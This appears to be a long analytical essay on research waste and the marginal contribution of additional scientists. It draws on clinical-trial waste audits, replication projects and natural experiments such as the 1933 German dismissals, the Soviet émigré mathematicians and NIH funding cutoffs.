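- Thirteen of 14 trials of hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 were rated high risk. Their results broadly agreed with those of RECOVERY, the large British trial, which found no benefit.

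Their most striking example, from outside the sample, is a 2017 Cochrane review of the new antiviral drugs for hepatitis C. The review rated every trial as having a high risk of bias and concluded that it could neither confirm nor reject that the drugs, which cure about 97% of patients, had any clinical effect.

Hamilton and colleagues chose their reviews deliberately, so their results show that the rule can class good trials as bad, but not how often it does. Raters also apply the rule inconsistently. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014) reported poor agreement between Cochrane reviewers and outside raters who used the same tool on physical therapy trials.

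The hydroxychloroquine trials show the difference between quality and marginal contribution. Their results were right and had some value as evidence. But if RECOVERY would have settled the question alone, they added little, however well designed they were. Pirosca and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a bad trial takes money and patients that a good trial needed. The bad trial's marginal contribution is then negative, which its quality rating alone doesn't reveal.

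### Audits that score trials one by one

Some auditors now follow one set of registered trials through every stage instead of multiplying averages from different studies. They count a trial as wasted if its investigators did not publish it, reported it inadequately or made an avoidable design error. Most of these audits use a scoring method from an earlier study of surgical trials, which found waste in 85.2% of those trials.

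| Audit | Trials | Unpublished | Any waste | Does an unclear risk of bias count as a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunotherapy | 164 | 90 | 127 (77%) | Yes |
| Acid reflux and hiatus hernia | 180 | 51 | 156 (87%) | Yes |
| Deep brain stimulation | 26 | 17 | 21 (81%) | Yes |
| Breast cancer treatment | 240 | 54 | 113 (47%) | No |

The immunotherapy audit is *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the reflux audit is *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global gastroesophageal* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Audits of gastric cancer trials (119 of 137) and weight-loss surgery trials (143 of 171) gave similar results.

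This agreement is weaker support for the original 85% than it appears, because the all-or-none scoring makes high totals likely. The usual tool for rating bias covers six aspects of a trial. If each had a 10% chance of being unclear or faulty, independently of the others, 47% of trials would have a flaw in at least one. Lin and colleagues also counted failure to cite a systematic review as a flaw, and 51% of trial reports cited none. They set the cutoff for reporting quality at the median score, so roughly half of the trials were bound to fall below it, however well they were reported. Their total also seems to include 12 published trials whose full reports they could not get.

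Clinical guidelines cited some of these supposedly wasted trials. They cited 36 of the 112 reflux trials published before 2023. Only 24 trials in the whole audit were free of waste, so at least 12 of the 36 counted as wasted.

Tang, Lin and colleagues scored breast cancer trials more leniently in *Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials comparing de-escalation and escalation* (2026). They did not count an unclear risk of bias as a flaw, since it usually reflected poor reporting, or penalise trials for failing to cite a review. Under these rules, 47% of the trials had some waste. The lenient scoring can't explain the whole difference, because only 23% of the breast cancer trials were unpublished, compared with 55% for immunotherapy. Breast cancer is a well-funded field, and the published trials appeared most often in two leading journals, *The Lancet Oncology* and the *Journal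 of Clinical Oncology*.

These audits can also be used to test whether reporting and design faults occur independently. In the breast cancer audit, 37 published trials had inadequate reports and 30 had design flaws. If the two were unrelated, about six trials would have both, and eight did. In the immunotherapy audit, all 12 poorly reported trials also had design flaws, compared with an expected six. In the reflux audit, 52 of the 55 poorly reported trials did, compared with an expected 42. The overlap is much larger where an unclear report automatically counts as a design flaw, which suggests that those auditors counted some faults twice.

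If we raise the share of well-designed studies among the original 25 usable reports in the same proportions, the loss becomes 79% with the reflux pattern, 85% with the immunotherapy pattern and 87% with the breast cancer pattern. The 85% estimate therefore depends less on correlation between faults than on what counts as a fault.

The samples are also very specialised. In the immunotherapy audit, about two-thirds of the trials concerned diseases other than cancer, mainly allergies. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* (Zeng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) covers electrodes implanted in the brain to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. It began with 2,271 registry records but excluded 2,178 because the trials were not labelled as phase III or IV, the late stages of testing. The final sample was 26 trials, with a median of 29 participants. With so few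 trials, the 81% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 60% to 90%.

These audits cannot be combined into an overall rate of waste because auditors do not agree on how to measure it. *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search* (Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) looked at 93 reviews and found such a wide range of tools that their results were difficult to compare.

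### Replication of laboratory research

Laboratory scientists seldom register their experiments in advance, so auditors can't easily count the ones that are never published. Scientists have instead repeated published experiments to see whether they get the same results. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the effect in the repeat was typically 85% smaller. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 on 47 experiments from Brazilian biomedical laboratories. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on which of five criteria the organisers used.

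A failed replication usually means that other laboratories could not have built on the result as published, even if the result was true, since small differences in cells, animals or technique can change an outcome. Poor reporting causes some of this loss. Researchers in the cancer project could not design a repeat of any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone, and had to ask the original scientists for details. Repeating experiments can be wasteful too, as Glasziou and Chalmers (2017) warned in *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*.

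### Fewer researchers or better methods

In 1994 the statistician Doug Altman called poor medical research a scandal and concluded that medicine needed less research, but better research. The audits support the call for better research much more strongly than the call for less.

Suppose 100 researchers do one study each, and each of the three stages in the 85% estimate eliminates half of the remaining studies. The field gets 12.5 sound studies. If it dismisses half of the researchers at random, it gets 6.25. If it keeps them all and raises the pass rate at each stage from 50% to 60%, it gets 21.6, or 73% more. At the old pass rates, the field would have to hire 73 more researchers to get that many.

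Pirosca and colleagues suggest that funders spend close to 10% of their budgets on improving trial methods, and accept that this may well mean fewer trials. If it meant 90 studies instead of 100, the field would break even once the pass rate at each stage reached about 52%. By the same arithmetic, a statistician who advises on 20 trials a year can have a larger marginal contribution than another investigator, because the statistician can remove faults from all 20. The instrument builder in the toy field made the star more productive in a similar way.

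Cutting the number of studies would work better if funders could tell which ones will be faulty, and size is one clue. In the immunotherapy audit, 83% of the trials with fewer than 550 participants had some waste, compared with 58% of the larger ones. But there were many more small trials, and they included 20 of the 37 trials with no waste, so a funder who refused to support any of them would have lost more than half of the sound trials.

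Researchers have left many easily fixed faults unfixed, which weakens the case for better methods. Glasziou and Chalmers (2018), in *Research waste is still a scandal*, report that a statistician and a medical student assessed 295 articles from leading medical journals in 1966 and found unjustified conclusions in almost 73% of them. Glasziou and Chalmers see progress since then but still a long way to go. Pirosca and colleagues make much the same recommendations that Altman and others had made for decades.

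Some remedies could also do harm. Pirosca and colleagues want funders and ethics committees to reject any trial without a statistician and an expert in trial methods. Hamilton and colleagues reply that teams could just give one of their members the title, and that seriously checking everyone's expertise would add to the paperwork that already slows trials down. They want evidence that such rules work before anyone imposes them.

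Newcomers join a field with its existing methods. If their studies fail as often as everyone else's, only one in eight will be sound, and waste will lower the average and the marginal contribution in the same proportion. This would hold in medicine and, if its research has similar faults, in alignment. Newcomers would add less than the average if they mostly ran small trials of their own, and more if they joined a large trial that was short of staff.

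## Natural experiments with scientists and money

Citation counts, reference lists and drug patents record work that somebody did, but not what the field would have produced without that person. Natural experiments can provide an estimate of this. A death, an expulsion or the opening of a border may change who works in some groups but not in others. If the reason some groups were affected has nothing to do with how well they were doing, the unaffected groups show roughly what would have happened to the others without the change.

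Economists usually compare changes in the affected group with changes in a similar unaffected group. Suppose departments that lost a scientist went from 10 papers a year to 7, while similar departments that lost nobody went from 12 to 11. Losing the scientist then accounts for two of the three papers lost per year, as long as both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Unlike a citation count, this estimate allows for replacement, because the department's output falls by less if colleagues take over the lost scientist's projects.

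The answer also depends on whose work the economists measure. A scientist's death may harm coauthors, make no difference to the department and help a rival group. The scientist's marginal contribution to the field is the sum of these effects, but most studies measure only one.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included university staff. Universities dismissed more than 1,000 academics. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals to measure how losing scientists affects a department's output. Losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation reflects how much departments typically differ), and the loss lasted for decades.

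In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a working paper that preceded the article, Waldinger (2012) followed the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of 35 German and Austrian universities from 1926 to 1980. The dismissals affected these departments very unevenly. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians but none of its physicists. An average department had about ten scientists, so a 10% loss meant one person.

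Waldinger used Allied bombing as a second natural experiment, because bombers could not aim at particular university buildings. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had recovered by 1961. Modern laboratories may be more vulnerable. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment to fires, explosions or floods suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output.

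Waldinger also ranked scientists by the citations to their work before the dismissals, to see whether it mattered who left.

| Scientist dismissed | Fall in the department's output, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Any scientist | 0.18–0.32 |
| One in the top half | 0.24–0.50 |
| One in the top 5% | 0.7–1.6 |

Losing a star therefore reduced a department's output four or five times as much as losing a typical dismissed scientist. But when Waldinger excluded the top 5%, the remaining dismissals still reduced output by a statistically significant amount.

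The estimate for stars may be too high. Waldinger seems to have estimated it from star dismissals alone, but departments that lost a star often lost other people too. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians and 8 of its 20 physicists, including the Nobel laureate James Franck and the future laureate Max Born. Some of the damage in the last row may come from the loss of less famous colleagues.

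The first row isn't an estimate for average scientists either, because the dismissed scientists were unusually good. We can work out how much better than average they were from their share of the citations to papers published from 1928 to 1932.

| Subject | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of citations | Citations per head, relative to those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 64.0% | 10.1 times |
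| Mathematics | 18.7% | 61.3% | 6.9 times |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 23.4% | 1.9 times |

The dismissed chemists come closest to a sample of ordinary scientists, and chemistry departments had the smallest loss of citations, while mathematics departments had the largest and most persistent. This suggests that an average scientist adds less to a department than the headline figure implies, but the separate estimates are imprecise because there are only 35 departments in each subject.

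### Whether the loss to a department was a loss to science

Departments with dismissals published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980 than Waldinger would have expected, a loss of about a third. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 such papers in that time. The loss comes to about 59 papers for each of the 163 dismissed scientists, eight times what they published on average.

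Most of the gap came from hiring. Departments that lost people hired less-cited replacements for decades, and those that lost stars hired much less-cited ones. Eminent scientists attract others, as when the mathematician David Hilbert helped bring Born to Göttingen and Born then helped bring Franck. The scientists who stayed did not become less productive, even when they had lost eminent colleagues. Some of the damage also came through teaching, because the doctoral students left behind did worse and German universities often hired their own graduates.

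Some researchers whom affected departments failed to hire may have gone to other departments. Suppose a physicist who would write two papers a year at either department joins an unaffected one instead of one with dismissals. The first department gains two papers a year and the second loses two, so the gap between them is four, but physics has lost nothing. Waldinger's total for affected departments may therefore greatly overstate the loss to science.

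Most of the dismissed scientists also found university posts abroad. A blog post about the paper *Bombs, Brains, and Science* calls the outcome seemingly zero-sum, because Princeton gained much of what Göttingen had lost. That probably overstates it, since emigration interrupted careers, and some of the scientists who could not leave died in concentration camps or killed themselves. But the example shows why a scientist can be irreplaceable to a department and much less so to a field.

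### Deaths of eminent life scientists

Unlike expulsion, death ends a scientist's work entirely. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% after the death and did not recover.

For a star with 100 coauthors, that equals losing the entire output of five to eight of them, in addition to the star's own work. The true loss would be smaller, because coauthors also write papers with one another and this sum counts each of those papers several times. Azoulay and colleagues also pointed out that studying a star's death does not measure what the field gained while the star was alive, and they could think of no experiment that would.

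Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, asked which coauthors suffer most when an eminent scientist dies. They identified 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and followed 9,263 pairs of a deceased scientist and a surviving coauthor. They measured how far apart each pair's expertise was by comparing the journals the two had published in. Two journals are close if their papers cite similar journals, and two researchers are close if the journals they published in are close on average.

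High-quality output fell after the death only for coauthors with similar expertise. The number of papers, however, fell significantly for the closest and the most distant coauthors, and least for those in between.

Si and Wang explain this with a simple model. A collaborator offers two benefits: an exchange of ideas, which is easiest between people with similar knowledge, and skills that the other person lacks. If d is the distance between them, from 0 to 1, the loss after a death is:

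loss = a(1 − d)^α + b·d^β

Here a is the weight on exchanging ideas, b is the weight on missing skills, and α and β are both greater than 1. For high-quality work, Si and Wang assume that b is close to zero, so the loss keeps falling as distance grows. Both benefits matter for the number of papers. With a = 2, b = 1 and both exponents equal to 2, the loss is 2 for the closest pair, 0.67 at a distance of two-thirds, and 1 for the most distant pair.

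An older theory, which multiplies the two benefits instead of adding them, predicts the largest loss at a middling distance, the reverse of what Si and Wang found. They describe their results as consistent with their model, not as a direct test of it, and other explanations are possible. For example, coauthors at a middling distance might have more alternative partners. Either way, the easiest collaborator to replace seems to be one who neither shares your specialty nor has a skill you can't find elsewhere.

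### Newcomers after a star's death

A scientist's coauthors are the people most likely to lose from the scientist's death, so studying only them gives a one-sided picture. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin 2015, revised 2018) examined the whole subfield around each of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield than they would have otherwise, while everyone else published 8% more on average.

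The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They drew on different earlier work, and a disproportionate share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader is alive, and that even afterwards they enter only subfields that are reasonably open to outside ideas. *One superstar funeral at a time*, Azoulay and Graff-Zivin's short account of the study, connects this to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

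These results can be consistent with a star's marginal contribution being close to zero at the end of their career, at least within the subfield. Suppose collaborators write 20 of a subfield's 100 papers each year. If their output falls by 30% after the star's death, the subfield loses 6 papers. If the other researchers write 8% more, it gains 6.4, and the total hardly changes.

But the newcomers would probably have written something anyway, and any subfields they left to enter this one lost their papers. The scientists who died had also already made most of their discoveries, since their median age at death was 61. Their deaths show what a field loses when an established leader stops working, which may be very different from what it would have lost if that person had never become a scientist.

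### Ordinary inventors and lost journals

A few natural experiments concern less eminent people. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died before about age 60, whether or not they were famous. Eight years after the death, their co-inventors were earning about 4% less, and their citation-weighted patents were down about 15%. The losses were mainly in close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to the value that builds up when two people work together for years, which a survivor cannot recover by hiring someone equally able.

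This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people matter to those who work with them. The 15% fall is larger than the 5–8% fall among coauthors of superstars who died, though patents and papers are too different for a direct comparison. But Jaravel and colleagues measured only the survivors' losses. A rival team may have patented some of the missing inventions, and another partner might have become just as valuable if the two inventors had never met. The losses also come from breaking up an existing partnership, which doesn't happen when somebody chooses not to enter a field.

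In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger studied the loss of access to other people's results rather than the loss of the people themselves. The First World War and the boycott that followed it cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side afterwards published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations than scientists who had relied on leading research from home. This partly supports the Newton hypothesis, but it doesn't show how many ordinary researchers a country needs to produce leading research.

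### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The cleanest test of what adding researchers does comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. For decades after a political campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation. They published almost only in Soviet journals, and the authorities opened their letters from abroad. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

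Borjas and Doran used this difference in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. American specialists in integral equations gained new colleagues and rivals, while American statisticians were hardly affected. Borjas and Doran measured how closely the earlier work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians overlapped with Soviet specialities, then compared how the mathematicians' output changed after 1992.

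The more an American's work overlapped with Soviet work, the more their output fell. An American with complete overlap (a correlation of 1 between the fields they published in and the Soviet ones) published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with a correlation of 0. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. Borjas and Doran describe this as the effect on the average American, but few had close to complete overlap. Among American mathematicians who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%.

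The quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap also wrote about 15% fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 5%. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss, but they did not produce more top papers than before. Mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing suffered most. Those with a complete overlap became about three times as likely to stop publishing altogether in any given year. Young mathematicians whose university hired an émigré were also about ten percentage points more likely to move, usually to a university that published much less.

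### Fixed numbers of jobs and journal pages

It would be surprising if knowledge itself caused these losses. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. After 1990, American mathematicians roughly tripled the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers, and they also paid more attention to Soviet work published years earlier.

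Borjas and Doran blame the limited number of jobs. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American PhD-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, and it fell in the 82 leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused.

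When the number of jobs is fixed, a newcomer adds only the difference between their output and that of the person they displace. The émigrés published an average of 27.2 papers from 1992 to 2008, compared with 6.8 for the Americans already there. If an average émigré displaced an average American who then published nothing, the net gain was about 20 papers, not 27. If the newcomer had published only as much as the average American, the gain would have been zero.

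Journal pages and readers' attention are also limited. If a journal publishes the same number of articles each year, an émigré's article can appear only in place of somebody else's. Borjas and Doran compared countries to separate this kind of competition from competition for jobs, because mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés still had to compete with Soviet authors for space in international journals. They found that both kinds reduced output.

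They conclude that there is no evidence the Soviets greatly enlarged American mathematics, but their estimates of the total effect are less clear. They used two methods to predict how many papers the existing American mathematicians would have published without the influx. For the 1990s, they extended each person's earlier career pattern. For the longer period to 2008, they used the whole data set and removed the estimated effect of overlap.

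| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Difference between actual total and prediction | −236 | +284 |
| Standard error of the difference | 190 | 167 |

In the 1990s, Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, or 1.6 fewer for every paper by an émigré. Over the longer period the shortfall was 149 a year, or about 0.3 per émigré paper. Counting the émigrés' own papers, the margin of error for the longer period runs from a net loss of about 40 papers a year to a net gain of about 610. That range includes both zero and 433, the gain we would expect if the émigrés had displaced nobody. For the 1990s, we can rule out a gain of that size if career patterns from before 1992 are a good guide to later years.

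A count of papers could also miss much of what the émigrés contributed. If they replaced weaker papers with better ones in the same journals, the total would stay the same while mathematics improved. Citations should capture some of that improvement. Over the longer period, citations were about 1,400 a year above the prediction, but the standard error was about 2,400, so we can conclude very little from this.

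### The émigrés' students

Researchers also train other researchers, so their total contribution could be much larger than that of their own papers. Borjas and Doran followed doctoral students from American universities after graduation. The students of Soviet émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than comparable students with American advisers, and received more citations.

After 1992, students published about 0.43 fewer papers a year if their American adviser's work overlapped completely with Soviet specialities. Students with a Soviet adviser published about 0.23 more, but they were 3% of students, so the average gain across all students was 0.03 × 0.23 ≈ 0.007 papers a year. The other 97% had American advisers with an average overlap of 0.09, which lowered the average by 0.97 × 0.09 × 0.43 ≈ 0.038 papers a year. Borjas and Doran conclude that the net effect on students was probably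 negative.

This result is fragile, because students choose their advisers and advisers choose their students. When Borjas and Doran compared earlier and later students of the same American adviser, the penalty for a complete overlap fell from about 0.4 papers to 0.18, with a standard error of 0.11. Using 0.18 in the same sum gives a loss of about 0.016 papers, which is still larger than the gain but could easily be due to chance. The gain for the émigrés' own students may also be partly due to the émigrés attracting better applicants.

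### Grants just above the funding line

Funding cut-offs create another kind of natural experiment. The NIH funds applications roughly in order of their reviewers' scores until its budget runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are very similar, so any later difference between them should be due mostly to the grant.

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compares applicants who narrowly won a standard NIH research grant with those who narrowly missed out. A grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that the applicants who missed out published about 14 papers in that time and the winners about 15. Someone who reads a winner's CV may mistakenly credit the grant with all 15.

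The most likely reason, according to Jacob and Lefgren, is that unsuccessful applicants get funding elsewhere. That makes the effect on the applicant a poor measure of the effect on the field. Suppose researcher A is denied an NIH grant but wins a foundation grant that would otherwise have gone to B. B's project ends, and the field loses B's papers. Comparing A with the NIH winners would show little loss, because it leaves out B.

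Other studies suggest that the terms of a grant matter as well as its size. Waldinger cites evidence that more money for a university increased the number of its papers but not their quality. He also cites evidence that grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failures and rewards long-run success, made scientists more likely to publish high-impact work.

To measure what a field gains from more money, we need to compare areas of research that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, uses differences created by the NIH's funding rules. Panels organised by scientific topic score the applications, but institutes organised mostly by disease fund them, each from its own budget. An area could therefore get more money in one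 year than another area with equally good applications. An additional $10 million led to between two and three more patents by pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies.

These estimates are better evidence of marginal contribution than the study of a 40% smaller NIH, which linked drugs to low-priority grants, because they compare areas that received more money with areas that received less. They also include work by people who used the results but never received a grant. Still, most patents never lead to a drug, and the extra money went to projects that had come close to winning a grant, not to people new to research.

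### How much the shocks say about average researchers

The people in these experiments were rarely average. The physicists whom German universities dismissed had ten times as many citations per head as their colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues, like Si and Wang, chose life scientists because they were eminent. The Soviet émigrés had published an average of 17.8 papers from 1978 to 1991, compared with 6.7 for the Americans they joined. Even the applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant had written competitive proposals. The inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' study are the main exception.

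Most of these studies also concern sudden losses. A death or dismissal leaves experiments unfinished and students without a supervisor, and a department may need years to recover. None of this happens when someone never joins a field, so the losses after a death probably overstate what a field loses when one fewer person enters it. The Soviet influx was also sudden, so its effects may overstate how much newcomers crowd others out. But Borjas and Doran found that the losses to individual mathematicians were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s, because people who stopped publishing seldom started again.

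The experiments still help show how a newcomer's contribution depends on jobs and funding. When the number of jobs is fixed, an average newcomer adds roughly nothing, however useful average researchers are. When funding arrives along with the newcomers, the displacement that Borjas and Doran found should be much weaker, though newcomers may still compete for supervisors and readers.

A lottery would test this more directly. A training programme with twice as many qualified applicants as places could admit people at random and follow both groups. Comparing them would show how the programme affected its participants, but not what the field gained, because a rejected applicant might enter the field another way and an admitted one might take a job that somebody else would have had. To measure the field's gain, a funder would have to assign extra places at random to whole research areas and compare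 the areas' results years later. The NIH's windfalls come close to this design for money, but nobody has run such an experiment with ordinary researchers.

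## Field size and the rate of progress

When Soviet mathematicians reached the United States, the number of jobs there hardly changed. More often, a field grows because a government or company pays for new posts and then looks for people to fill them. A field that adds 10% more researchers this way might make 10% more progress, or it might make less. The newcomers may be weaker than existing researchers because the field has run out of good applicants. Or they may be just as good but get in one another's way by repeating work, competing for the same readers or using up the easiest problems. Choosing applicants more carefully can deal with the first problem but not with this congestion.

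### Physicists hired in a boom and a slump

Price proposed that half of a field's papers are written by a group about as large as the square root of its number of authors. He also thought that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. If the number of good researchers grew as the square root of a field's size, the field would have to quadruple in size to double its number of good researchers.

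Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested Price's view on American physics. For each year from 1963 to 1975, they counted the new assistant professors in departments that award doctorates. Hiring rose and then fell sharply over this period. If departments hired the best applicants first, they would have taken weaker ones during the boom, and a smaller share of those hires would have done useful work. Cole and Meyer treated a hire as a contributor if anyone cited their work within three years of the appointment. The share of contributors stayed about the same.

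They concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter, so if physics hires 20% more people, it gets 20% more contributors. Nintil quotes them as rejecting both Price's assumption and the suggestion, which Stephen Cole co-wrote in 1972, that physics could shrink without slowing down.

Most of the additional physicists still had little visible influence. Of roughly 840 hired between 1963 and 1965, 376 (45%) received no citations in eleven years. Only 25% received five or more citations to their work from any one of the four periods that Cole and Meyer examined. Even so, a department that hired twice as many people could expect twice as many contributors.

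Nintil points out that physics could have avoided hiring the uncited people if departments had been able to identify them beforehand. The steady share of uncited people suggests that departments could not, since they did no better in the slump, when they had fewer posts to fill and could be choosier. However, Cole and Meyer also blamed the tighter job market for a fall in the number of talented young scientists, so better selection and a weaker pool of applicants may have offset each other.

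One citation in three years is a low bar, so meeting it is weak evidence of who makes major discoveries. A larger field also produces more citations, so the share of newcomers who are cited could hold steady even if their work got somewhat worse. Cole and Meyer counted people who contributed to physics, not how fast physics advanced. Their result is good evidence that American departments were not running out of competent physicists in the 1960s, but it doesn't show how much additional physics those people produced.

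### Falling output per researcher

The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by a factor of 18.

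In the 2017 working paper of the same name, they found similar declines almost everywhere they looked.

| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time it takes to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| Average across a sample of US firms | about 10% | 7 years |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% | 14 years |

For the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold, and research productivity, which is the growth rate of the economy's efficiency divided by that effort, fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since the growth rate itself fell only by a factor of 41 ÷ 23, or about 1.8. The effort figure is also rough, because it is spending on "intellectual property products", which include music, books and films as well as research, divided by the earnings of college-educated men.

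These numbers depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a fixed percentage improvement, and they suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies chip density about a millionfold. If we count transistors added instead of percentage gains, the average chip researcher achieved over 50,000 times as much per year at the end of that period as at the start. Percentages are probably the better measure for living standards, but we might prefer a plain count for something like the number of diseases with a cure.

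Even on their definition, falling productivity does not mean that an additional researcher adds little, because productivity here is an average over everybody working at the time. Suppose a field's growth in a given year is

growth = c × S^λ ÷ D

where S is the number of researchers, D is how difficult the remaining ideas are, c is a constant and λ (lambda) measures congestion. If λ is 1, nobody gets in anyone's way, and 10% more researchers produce 10% more growth. If λ is 0.5, they produce about 5% more. In general, the marginal contribution is λ times the average contribution.

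The chip data fit both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Growth stayed constant while S rose 18-fold, so the remaining ideas became 18 times harder to find if λ = 1, and about 4 times harder if λ = 0.5. Congestion alone is a less plausible explanation. If D had not changed, λ would have to be zero, and chip makers could have dismissed 17 of every 18 researchers without slowing down. Companies paying those salaries would probably have noticed, so at least part of the fall in productivity is due to harder problems. Harder problems affect newcomers and veterans alike, so they would lower the average and marginal contributions together, and we cannot infer the ratio between the two from the fall.

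An additional researcher may also use up ideas that others would have found later. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast. Part of a newcomer's contribution is then only to make discoveries happen sooner, but that can still be valuable. For example, a cancer drug that arrives five years early saves patients who would otherwise have died in those years.

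*Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) argues that people may have become worse at finding ideas. Teaching staff at American universities grew from about 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million, and academics compete for publications and citations, which may be poor measures of useful work. Research may also have fewer geniuses than it once did. If this is right, a newcomer's contribution depends on where they work, and someone who joins a well-run laboratory might avoid most of the decline.

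Growth can even make existing researchers more productive. Works in Progress cites an estimate that software firms in Seattle are 8% more productive at innovating because Microsoft is nearby. But studies that measure progress against resources in a single project or field have usually found diminishing returns. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) found that measurable progress in large scientific efforts such as weather forecasting grew far more slowly than the resources invested.

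### Attention in very large fields

Congestion may also affect readers. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year produces about three a day, which a determined specialist could skim, while a field that publishes 100,000 produces 274 a day. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that readers and reviewers who cannot keep up fall back on papers they already know. They argue that authors respond by presenting new work as an extension of famous papers, and that so many new ideas arrive at once that none gets enough attention to spread.

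To test this, they examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers' yearly citations held steady, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of theirs each year.

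Large fields are usually old, though, and an old field's list of classics may be stable because the field found the right ones. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule this out directly. When they compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The comparison between small and large fields implies a rise of about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so only about a third of the difference remains after accounting for age and subject.

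The change in individual authors' citation habits is harder to explain by a field's age. Within electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-1% paper when the field was ten times larger. Authors who had entered when the field was small also changed their habits.

Congestion of this kind has little effect when a field grows slightly. By the same estimate, 10% growth raises a field's year-to-year correlation by only about 0.004. But congestion affects everyone in the field, so it can still reduce what newcomers add. If a 10% expansion made every researcher 1% less productive, the field's output would rise by 8.9% instead of 10%.

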